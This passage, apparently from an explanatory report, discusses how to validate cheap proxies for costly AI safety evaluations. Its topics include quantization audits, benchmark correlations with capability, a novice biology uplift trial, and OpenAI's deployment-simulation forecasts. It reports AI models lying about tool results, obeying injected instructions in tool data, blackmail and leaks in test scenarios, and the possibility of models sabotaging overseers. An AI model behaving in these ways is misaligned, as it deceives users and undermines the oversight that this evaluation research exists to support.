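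The audit has one author, both judges are language models, and the prompts were single requests in English. It cannot show how larger models respond to compression. Compression also does not always reduce safety. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier research in which compression sometimes made models refuse more, and moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness.

An independent study found a similar gap for bias. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, gave three models 12,148 questions that the supplied text did not answer, so the correct choice was always "unknown". They ran every question five times and selected those where the uncompressed model never chose the stereotyped answer. When compressed to 4 bits, the models began to choose it on 2.2% to 5.6% of these questions. Random variation between runs explains some of this, but probably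 not most of it, because the same figure at 8 bits was under 1%.

They measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts sample text better. Their abstract reports that perplexity rose by less than 3% at 4 bits for all three models, but their table shows rises of 2.8%, 4.0% and 10.5%. So perplexity gave some warning for at least one model.

### Holding out whole families and methods

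Evaluators usually estimate how a proxy will do on new cases by testing it on cases they set aside. If they pick those cases at random, most will have close relatives among the cases they keep. For example, if they set aside a copy of Llama quantized with GPTQ, they will usually keep a copy of the same model quantized with AWQ. A random split therefore shows how the proxy does on more copies of the same models made with the same methods. To learn how it does on a new model family or quantization method, they have to hold out every copy from that family or made with that method.

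Kadadekar's rows show how much this can matter. Suppose the developer had validated her score on the 22 GGUF copies with four or more bits. None was a hidden-danger row, so she could be 95% confident that such rows made up less than 13% of similar copies. If she then switched to AWQ and GPTQ, which also use four bits, 7 of the 11 copies would be hidden-danger rows. If she had instead mixed all 33 copies and split them at random, around 21% of each half would have been hidden-danger rows, a rate far too high for GGUF and far too low for AWQ and GPTQ.

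The results also differ just as sharply between model families. None of the four AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen models was classed as a hidden-danger row, while all seven copies from the other three families were. In the smaller Qwen model, quality collapsed along with safety, so a quality check would have caught the problem. A developer who had tested only Qwen might have concluded that the check worked.

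Holding out families matters even more when the evaluator fits a rule to her data. Rath and Maliakkal report these results at 3 bits:

| Model | Rise in perplexity | Previously unbiased questions that became biased |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.5% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 83.3% | 21.1% |

Within each model, perplexity and new biases both tended to rise as the number of bits fell, so perplexity would have ranked that model's copies fairly well. But an evaluator who used Qwen's results to estimate new bias from perplexity would get 6.0 / 27.5, or about 0.22 points of new bias for each 1% rise in perplexity. That rate predicts 2.2% for Mistral, an eighth of the true figure. If she held out random rows instead of a whole model, the fit would include some of Mistral's results and could adjust to them.

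The evaluator should hold out whatever will be new when she uses the proxy. If she will apply it to next year's models, she can fit it on models released before some date and test it on later ones. Kadadekar used a weaker check for a separate screen based on the wording of refusals, leaving out one row at a time.

Holding out families leaves few tests, because four families give only four results, however many copies each contains. A proxy that fails in a third of all families would still pass in all four about 20% of the time, so adding families is more useful than adding copies.

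### How pooling misleads

Mixing different kinds of case can also create a relationship that exists in none of them, as in Schultzberg's example of two classes with a pooled squared correlation of 0.81. Within each class, the effects on the proxy and on the target have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0. Pooling adds the variation between the class averages of −3 and +3, which is 3² = 9, to each variance and to the covariance:

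pooled variance = 1 + 9 = 10

pooled covariance = 0 + 9 = 9

pooled squared correlation = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

All of the covariance comes from the gap between the classes. With class averages of −1 and +1, the squared correlation would be 0.25, and with −10 and +10 it would be 0.98. An evaluator can therefore make a useless proxy look excellent by including cases that differ greatly. The developer could do this accidentally by pooling nearly intact 8-bit copies with badly damaged 2-bit ones.

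Schultzberg also simulated decisions based on a pooled figure. The proxy was good in one class (a squared correlation of 0.72) and nearly useless in the other (0.02), and the pooled value was 0.27. He used the pooled data to set a rule for releasing changes without the costly test, aiming for at most 5% of released changes to be harmful. In the class where the proxy was nearly useless, the rule released 9.8% of changes, and 10.6% of those were harmful. A rule based on that class alone required such a large improvement in the proxy that it released nothing.

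He suggests two checks. An evaluator can fit the relationship separately in each class and test whether the slopes differ. She can also predict the outcomes of held-out changes and plot the true outcomes against her predictions. If the relationship carries over, the points should scatter around a line through the origin with a slope of 1.

The main practical argument for pooling is that both checks need enough data in every class. When Schultzberg divided his headline experiments into ten classes, each class had between 9 and 27, too few to establish a relationship in any of them. An evaluator with classes that small can run the costly test on more cases or give up on replacing it for now, but merging the classes would not solve the problem.

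### Knowledge tests and the laboratory trial

Developers also use tests of hazardous knowledge as a proxy for harmful uplift. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has questions about why a laboratory experiment went wrong and how to fix it. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. More recently, Beam scored 52% on the text-only questions, tying for third among 13 models, while experts scored 21.1% (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

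Other written tests gave different results for the 2025 models. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model OpenAI tested beat the human average of 40% on virology troubleshooting, but they all scored below the median expert's 42% on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols.

A model does well on these tests because it has learned a lot from text and can reason about a problem that an expert has described. To succeed with the model's help, a novice also has to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and do the work by hand. An evaluator can separate the model's knowledge from the uplift it gives novices by first having novices answer the test questions with the model's help, and then having them use it to do laboratory work.

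Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) took the first of these steps in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Some novices could use language models, and the others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. However, the models often did better alone than the novices did using them.

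Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports the same pattern in scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. Experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models working alone 55% to 61%. Part of the gap between the novices and the latest models arises because the novices used older models. The novices' figure also comes from a small group, since only ten people took the written tests.

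The second step required a randomized trial. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together stand in for making a virus. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked answers should not explain a poor result.

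In the group with language models, 4 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the other group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. With it, they estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with language models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

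### Failed proxy, weak power or older models

The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate benefit. Its planners expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete the core sequence, a ratio of about 2.1, and they recruited enough people for a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 12%. The interval around 0.79 still includes the planners' expected ratio. A new trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate.

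A finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't show that there was no uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends planning such studies for 95% power and, when they find no significant difference, testing whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. Both intervals in this trial end at 2.62, so for these tasks and models it rules out such an effect if the threshold is a fivefold increase, but not if it is a doubling.

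Low statistical power could explain why the groups finished at similar rates, but it can't explain the errors in the participants' chat logs. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the logs with colleagues from SecureBio, which developed the Virology Capabilities Test, and the research organisation RAND. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Models that outscored virologists on experts' questions were giving novices wrong answers, which the novices may not have known enough to notice. Hong and colleagues also report that people who used the models more did no better on the one task with enough successes to check, and that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

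This is good evidence that an expert-level score did not mean expert-level help for a novice in 2025, but much weaker evidence about whether knowledge tests can predict uplift at all. Like a questionnaire, a knowledge test could still rank the models correctly, or show when a new model gives more help than the last. To find out, evaluators need laboratory results for models with different scores. The trial let participants switch freely between models, so it provides only one comparison, for all the models together.

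The models have also improved since the trial, which began with o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give more accurate advice. If a new trial found that novices now benefit a great deal, the 2025 result would be little guide to current risk. It would still be evidence against using "outscores the experts" as the threshold for danger, because the 2025 models had already crossed it.

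For these tests, a false alarm is also a less serious error than a false pass. If the 2025 models gave novices little real help, developers who tightened their safeguards because of high scores took precautions they didn't yet need. A false pass seems less likely, because a model would have to help a novice substantially with a subject on which it answers test questions badly. Knowledge tests may therefore be better at ruling out danger from weak models than at showing which strong models are dangerous. But developers mostly need to assess strong models, which now routinely outscore experts on these tests.

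Newer tests come closer to laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data, partly because tests based on published charts and images may miss the ambiguity of real results. These tasks could reveal some mistakes that earlier tests missed, but they still test the model without a novice using it.

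A larger trial could separate the three explanations by giving one group the mid-2025 models, a second group 2026 models and a third only the internet. If low statistical power hid a real benefit in 2025, the group with the mid-2025 models should now do better than the internet-only group. If the mid-2025 models were too weak to help, only the group with 2026 models should do better. If neither group did better than the internet-only group, even though the 2026 models score far higher on the knowledge tests, those tests would have failed as a proxy for what novices can do in a laboratory.

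## Checking whether a third factor produces the agreement

Each generation of models has scored higher on virology tests. If novices who use the models also get better laboratory results with each generation, the tests will agree with the costly laboratory evaluation, but perhaps only because newer models are better at nearly everything. General capability would then be a third factor producing the agreement, and the tests might not show which of two equally capable models helps novices more.

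Other factors can also make a proxy and a costly evaluation agree. Both may reward ordinary answer quality, such as following instructions and not inventing facts, or they may use the same judge. For the developer's compressed copies, the factor might be the number of bits.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with measures of other things. For example, a depression questionnaire should match diagnoses of depression more closely than diagnoses of anxiety. The two conditions often occur together, so a questionnaire that really detects anxiety could match diagnoses of depression fairly well. A researcher would discover the mistake only by also comparing the questionnaire with diagnoses of anxiety.

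Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both ideas to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for the main analysis. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked the models differently. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks for the same concept. Strong correlation with capability is a warning that capability may be driving the safety scores. Weak agreement within a concept isn't necessarily a fault, since "bias", for example, may cover several unrelated tendencies.

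In one question from the bias benchmark BBQ, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with an average difference of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

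The scoring method can also be a third factor. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, those that used an LLM judge tended to agree with each other regardless of what they were meant to measure. In a single regression, the coefficient was 0.53 for using the same kind of scoring (an LLM judge or not) and −0.06 for measuring the same concept. Some of this agreement may come from the free-form answers that LLM judges grade, rather than from the judges.

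Desai and colleagues also found that models which refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. An evaluator using a proxy for safe refusal should therefore check that the proxy doesn't just measure a general reluctance to answer.

### The Safetywashing study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known check of safety benchmarks against capability in *Safetywashing*. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They used principal component analysis to give each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 capability benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sum of the benchmark scores on which the models differ most, and here that sum captured 71% of the variation. They then correlated the capability score with the scores on each safety benchmark, arranged so that higher always meant safer.

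| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so the tests in the top three rows look much like further capability tests. *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

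Ren and colleagues counted any correlation with capability below 0.40 as low, even a strongly negative one. This makes sense if the worry is that a developer will advertise a larger model as a safer one. But for someone validating a proxy, a correlation of −0.67 matters as much as one of 0.67, because if scores on two tests both get worse as models become more capable, capability could still produce the agreement between them.

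They also warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark with random scores would have a correlation near zero.

A high correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark is bad. More capable models are usually newer, and their developers may have done more safety work on them, so even a good measure of safety could correlate with capability for a while. The correlation also depends on which models the researchers include, and adding a few weak models with unusually thorough safety training could lower it.

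### WildChat and Petri

In June 2026, OpenAI published a case of agreement between two tests that seem to have little in common. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) mainly investigated whether WildChat conversations can predict failure rates in deployment, but they also used the conversations to rank 15 models from four companies. The models wrote replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model, then judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a list of what should count. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by how often it found a problem.

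Sheahan and Carroll compared this ranking with one from Petri, an automated audit that Anthropic developed. Petri generates artificial multi-turn conversations designed to draw out high-stakes misalignment such as deception, subverting oversight and self-preservation. The Petri scores came from a chart that the AI researcher Jan Leike published in January. Some points on the chart had no labels, so they used release dates to work out which models those points represented.

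Eleven models appeared in both rankings. The rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order. Moving one model two places in otherwise identical rankings would give the same figures. Agreement this close is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is also surprising, because WildChat conversations are so mundane. About two thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

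Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations:

- **A broad safety disposition.** Models that behave well in ordinary conversations also tend to behave well when the stakes are high.
- **Everyday failures.** Petri's overall score depends largely on common problems, such as inventing facts, misjudging when to refuse and complying too readily, and WildChat reveals the same problems.

They say they don't know which explanation is right. An evaluator could learn something about high-stakes behavior from cheap, ordinary prompts if there is a broad disposition. But if everyday failures drive both scores, she would learn only about those, and a model that was pleasant in conversation but willing to sabotage its overseers could rank near the top of both lists.

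An evaluator could test this by splitting the Petri score. People who don't know which model was involved would label every failure in Petri's conversations as high-stakes or everyday. The evaluator would then give each model a separate score for each kind. If a broad disposition explains the agreement, the WildChat ranking should still match the ranking on high-stakes failures alone. If everyday failures explain it, most of the match should disappear. She would need enough conversations to measure high-stakes failures precisely, since noisy scores would weaken the correlation under either explanation. She would also need to account for the models' release dates, because the two sets of scores show a similar trend over time.

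Sheahan and Carroll also raise the concern that an OpenAI judge may be biased when grading OpenAI models. The judge wasn't told which model had written each reply, but OpenAI's models follow similar policies, and the judge might score answers that reflect those policies higher. To check, they repeated the grading with o3. The new ranking of the 15 models had a correlation of 0.971 with the old one, and only 5 of the 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias, so a judge from another company would have been a better check. The agreement with Petri is somewhat reassuring, because a strong bias towards OpenAI's models would have made the two rankings differ unless Petri's scores had the same bias.

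### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

If either general capability or a broad safety disposition determined how models score on most safety tests, different tests would rank them in roughly the same order. In tests of agents, they don't. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks:

- In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides whether each was safe.
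- InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data its tools return.
- AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks.
- AgentDojo also tests resistance to hidden instructions, but only five models completed it.

The rank correlation was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. These benchmarks test different behaviors, so all three can be valid despite the low correlations. But a developer who used one in place of another would often choose a different model.

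The influence of capability also depended on how Wang and colleagues scored the results. They measured capability with MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1, the official score | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Average of sensitivity and specificity | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Specificity alone | 0.16 | 0.07 |

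F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, and gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. A program that called every record unsafe would have an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Specificity seems least affected by capability, but a program that called every record safe would score perfectly on it.

Newer models show the same disagreement. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and a benchmark of misaligned conduct under pressure to meet targets. The four rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.10. This measure of agreement is 1 when all the rankings match and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest on AgentHarm, but every AgentDojo attack on them succeeded. Grok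 4.20 was the least safe on AgentHarm and did best on AgentDojo. The InjecAgent ranking contained little information, because ten of the 12 models had a failure rate of zero.

Both studies are some evidence against a safety disposition that covers both agents and chat. They provide less evidence about whether a safety disposition exists within conversation, where WildChat and Petri agree.

Correlations across a small set of models establish little. After testing seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

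The audit has other limits. It ran each test once per model, and MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge rather than skill at using tools. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can look safer than it is. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score but got only 30% on GPQA.

### Adjusting for capability

An evaluator who has measured the third factor can calculate how much agreement remains without it. Suppose that across a set of models a proxy correlates with the target at 0.60, capability correlates with the proxy at 0.80, and capability correlates with the target at 0.70. The partial correlation subtracts the agreement that capability would produce on its own, then rescales the result:

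(0.60 − 0.80 × 0.70) / √[(1 − 0.80²) × (1 − 0.70²)] = 0.04 / 0.43 ≈ 0.09

Controlling for capability reduces the correlation from 0.60 to 0.09, so the proxy is almost no help in predicting which of two equally capable models is safer. If capability had correlated at only 0.30 with both the proxy and the costly evaluation, the partial correlation would have been 0.56, and capability would have explained little of the agreement. The estimate is imprecise when there are few models. With 18 models, the 95% interval around 0.09 would run from about −0.4 to 0.55.

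By the same formula, a third factor could account for all of the 0.973 correlation between WildChat and Petri only if its correlations with the two scores multiplied to 0.973, so each would have to be at least 0.973. Release date would have to match both rankings almost perfectly, which seems unlikely. Everyday failures could account for the correlation if both scores consist mostly of them.

Adjusting for capability removes only part of its influence if capability is measured with error. Suppose that random error makes up a fifth of the variance in the first example's capability score. The score's correlations with the proxy and the target would fall to about 0.72 and 0.63, and the partial correlation would rise from 0.09 to 0.28. The evaluator might think the proxy tracks the target apart from capability, when most of the 0.28 comes from capability she failed to measure. Using a knowledge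 test to adjust for an agent's ability to act can cause a similar problem.

Wang and colleagues used a rank-based partial correlation. They ranked the models on each test, removed the part of each ranking that capability predicted, and correlated what was left. They compared three of the benchmarks with three further tests, which measured whether models complete customer-service tasks, avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resist jailbreaks. Only the adjusted correlation between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks was clearly different from zero, at 0.72 across 19 models (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97).

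The correlation between the two tests is good evidence of convergent validity, since both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. Both also used an OpenAI model as the grader, which could have inflated the correlation, but it fell only to 0.67 when refusal rates from a Gemini judge replaced AgentHarm's score. The weak results are harder to interpret because, with 18 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more and could easily have missed useful relationships.

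A simpler method is to compare models within bands of similar capability. Suppose an evaluator has nine models, three in each of three bands. They form 27 pairs from different bands and 9 from the same band. If the proxy and the target both follow capability, the proxy will order the 27 pairs correctly. If it does no better than chance within bands, it might get 5 of the other 9 right. It would then order 32 of the 36 pairs correctly, or 89%, while being useless for comparing models of similar capability.

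This comparison needs models that are similar in capability but differ in safety, and such models exist. In a larger set of 41 models, Wang and colleagues found that the safety scores of the more capable models ranged from 0.01 to 1.00 on the blackmail and leaking scenarios, and from 0.45 to 0.99 on jailbreaks. Grouping models into capability bands requires no assumption about the shape of the relationship between capability and safety scores, but each band may contain only a few models, and a wide band still mixes stronger and weaker ones.

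### Predicting the wrong outcome

Another way to look for a third factor is to ask whether a score predicts the wrong outcome as well as it predicts the right one. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns this question into a statistical test. The procedure has three steps:

1. Convert the score into a probability of each outcome, fitting a separate conversion for each on data set aside for the purpose.
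2. For every case, calculate how far each probability was from what happened.
3. Test whether the errors are larger for the wrong outcome than for the right one.

The score passes if it predicts the right outcome better than one particular wrong outcome. A failure is inconclusive, because the score may predict the wrong outcome or there may be too few cases to tell. Passing isn't enough to show that the score is valid, since it may still predict both outcomes badly.

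Coston gives the example of a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. Its AUC is 0.63 for predicting whether first-year grades are above the median and 0.89 for predicting whether the student is white. The model passes the test for gender but not for race.

The result for race is less clear than it looks, because 93% of the students in the data are white. Suppose a score contained no information at all. The best it could do would be to give every student a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. Using log loss, a standard measure of error for probabilities, its average error would be:

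Race: −(0.93 × ln 0.93 + 0.07 × ln 0.07) ≈ 0.25

Grades: −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69

The useless score would appear to predict race much better than grades. This could be why a second model, which Coston trained to hide race, also failed the test, even though its score correlated less with race (0.10) than with first-year grades (0.16). The AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, so the gap between 0.89 and 0.63 is better evidence that the original model predicts race.

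An evaluator can avoid this problem by making the two outcomes equally common. To test a deception proxy, she could compare how well it predicts which half of her models deceives more with how well it predicts which half is more capable. With only 20 models, the result would probably be inconclusive unless the difference was large. The test is better suited to thousands of cases, such as individual conversations scored by a probe. She could then check whether the probe predicts deception better than it predicts something harmless, such as whether the conversation is about computer code.

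### Using a proxy that follows a third factor

A proxy that follows capability can still predict a target that also follows capability. In the example with the partial correlation of 0.09, the proxy alone explains 36% of the variation in the target, capability alone explains 49%, and the two together explain 49.4%. The evaluator probably already has capability scores, so running the proxy as well would barely improve the prediction.

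Using a proxy that follows capability would also be risky if capability and the target later stopped being correlated. In Wang and colleagues' original set of models, capability correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. Such a proxy would have tended to misrank those models for blackmail. The negative correlation weakened to −0.16 when they added newer models, so even the direction of such a relationship may not be stable.

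A third factor distorts a comparison less when it is the same in every case the evaluator compares. The Brier score, for example, measures how close a model's stated probabilities are to the actual outcomes, and researchers often use it to judge whether a model's confidence is warranted. Ren and colleagues found that across language models it correlates at 0.96 with accuracy, so comparing models' scores mostly shows which ones are more accurate. But if a researcher compares two ways of adjusting one model's confidence without changing its answers, accuracy stays fixed, and the Brier score can show which adjustment works better.

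The evaluator can also narrow the claim to what the proxy measures. If everyday failures explain the agreement between WildChat and Petri, rankings from WildChat are still useful to someone who wants a chatbot that invents fewer facts, but they don't support a claim about deception or sabotage.

The developer knows the third factor before running any test, because she chooses how many bits each copy will have. Her quality score is therefore useful only if it distinguishes safe from unsafe copies with the same number of bits. The AWQ and GPTQ copies in Kadadekar's audit suggest that it often doesn't.

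## Forecasting deployment behaviour and checking the forecast

So far the developer has compared her quality score with verdicts she already had. She could instead write down what she expects the costly test to show for her next 20 copies, send the list to a colleague, and only then run the test.

Agreement that she finds afterwards is weaker evidence than a successful forecast fixed in advance, because she can try many versions of her proxy instead of one. Suppose she can choose among three quality measures and three cutoffs, and can leave out one of four model families or none. That gives her 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 versions. If each had an independent 5% chance of matching the verdicts by luck, the chance that at least one would match is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%. The versions overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

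Making the forecast before the verdicts are known matters only because it stops the forecaster from choosing the measure, cutoff and families to fit them. If she would have made the same choices whatever the verdicts were, a match is equally good evidence whether she made the forecast before or after seeing them. But nobody else can check that, and she may not be sure of it herself.

Forecasting a rate also exposes errors of scale, which a correlation does not detect.

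### Prediction evaluations

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Chan (2024) proposed grading evaluators on forecasts of this kind. In a prediction evaluation, a developer sees a model's results on one set of tests and predicts its results on a different set. A judge then runs the second set and scores the predictions. The idea is that a developer who can't predict how her model will do on somewhat different tests probably can't predict how it will behave in the real world either.

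Chan's main example is a regulator who must approve risky models before release. The regulator builds a wider set of tests of the same type as those the developer submitted. The developer reads a detailed description of the new tests in a monitored room where she can't run them, and predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each one. If she could run the tests, she could simply report the results, and her accuracy would show nothing about her understanding. If her predictions are poor, the regulator could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

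For yes-or-no questions, Chan treats accuracy near 50% as a sign that a developer understands the model poorly. That benchmark is right only if the model succeeds at about half the tasks. Otherwise, a developer can beat 50% by always giving the more common answer. Chan also suggests comparing the developer with people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size, and this comparison avoids the problem.

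Underestimating a dangerous capability may do more harm than overestimating it, but a regulator who punishes underestimates more heavily gives developers a reason to overestimate everything. Chan suggests grading the reasoning behind each prediction as well, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate.

Chan also raises an objection to the whole idea. A developer who is unsure whether her results will carry over could run more tests, and if the model passes them all, it may not matter that some results surprised her. This is a fair point about the tests she can run, but no set of tests covers everything users will do. How much past results surprised her gives some indication of how far she can trust her results beyond the tests. A more serious limitation is that the second set also consists of tests, so predicting its results well does not show that she can predict what happens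 after release.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation study

In June 2026, researchers at OpenAI published forecasts that they had checked against real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed old conversations with a new model. Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for the monthly rent in three cities, got an answer, and then asked for the yearly totals. The researchers keep everything up to her last message, delete GPT-5.2's reply and let the unreleased GPT-5.4 write one. The full method has five steps:

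1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations, and keep what came before each one.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the instructions for an LLM judge, and use it to count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, use the same judge on real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

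This proxy samples something very close to the target. The costly verdict is the rate in real use, which arrives only after release.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracked 20 behaviours, of which 11 were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The others were mostly dishonest or evasive conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned. GPT-5 Thinking was the judge throughout.

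Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4, which means that they put them on public record before seeing the outcomes:

- The simulation forecasts the 20 rates better than an assumption of no change from GPT-5.2.
- For harmful content, it forecasts them better than estimates from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's collection of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved.
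- No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in more than about 3 of every 100,000 answers.

They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the final forecasts were blind to the outcomes even though they were completed after the release. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, which made both comparisons less favourable to the simulation.

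| Stage | Better than "no change" | p | Better than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 behaviours | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Here p is the chance of an average advantage at least this large if neither method were better. Williams and colleagues accept that the final figure of 0.047 is not a confirmatory result, since they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Challenging Prompts was also a weak baseline for forecasting rates. To turn its scores into rates, the researchers fitted a two-parameter line to data from three earlier models for each behaviour. For non-violent crime, this gave an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000, compared with a true rate of 11.4.

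The registration let readers follow these changes. Without it, a paper could have reported only the April figures, including the 0.006.

### Predicting the direction of change

Challenging Prompts is better suited to the simpler question of whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on harmful content whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. They predicted the direction of change by comparing two simulated rates, so that any constant bias in the simulation would cancel out.

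| New model | Large changes | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 12 | 7 |

This is the study's best result for the simulation, though only the four GPT-5.4 predictions were blind. The researchers made the other nine after the models were in use. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the test's extremism prompts, so the scores were tied at zero and could not show a direction. Without those cases, the totals would be 9 of 10 for the simulation and 7 of 10 for Challenging Prompts.

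The result still makes sense given what the two tests are based on. Challenging Prompts measures how a model handles requests that earlier models handled badly. A new model can improve on those requests and get worse on ordinary ones, which are far more common.

### Comparison with assuming no change

Across 60 pairs of a behaviour and a model, the simulated and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weak evidence that the simulation forecasts well, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. ChatGPT models state fabricated facts more than 50 times as often as they produce extremist content, so any method that roughly reflects how common each behaviour is will get a high correlation. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts correlate with the outcomes at about 0.88 on the same scale, and GPT-5.2's old rates correlate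 with those outcomes almost as well, at about 0.87.

The typical error is no more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a research summary, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast rate of 10 might correspond to a true rate of 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change also gave a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

The methods differ in which behaviours they get wrong. These are some of the rates per 100,000 answers:

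| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
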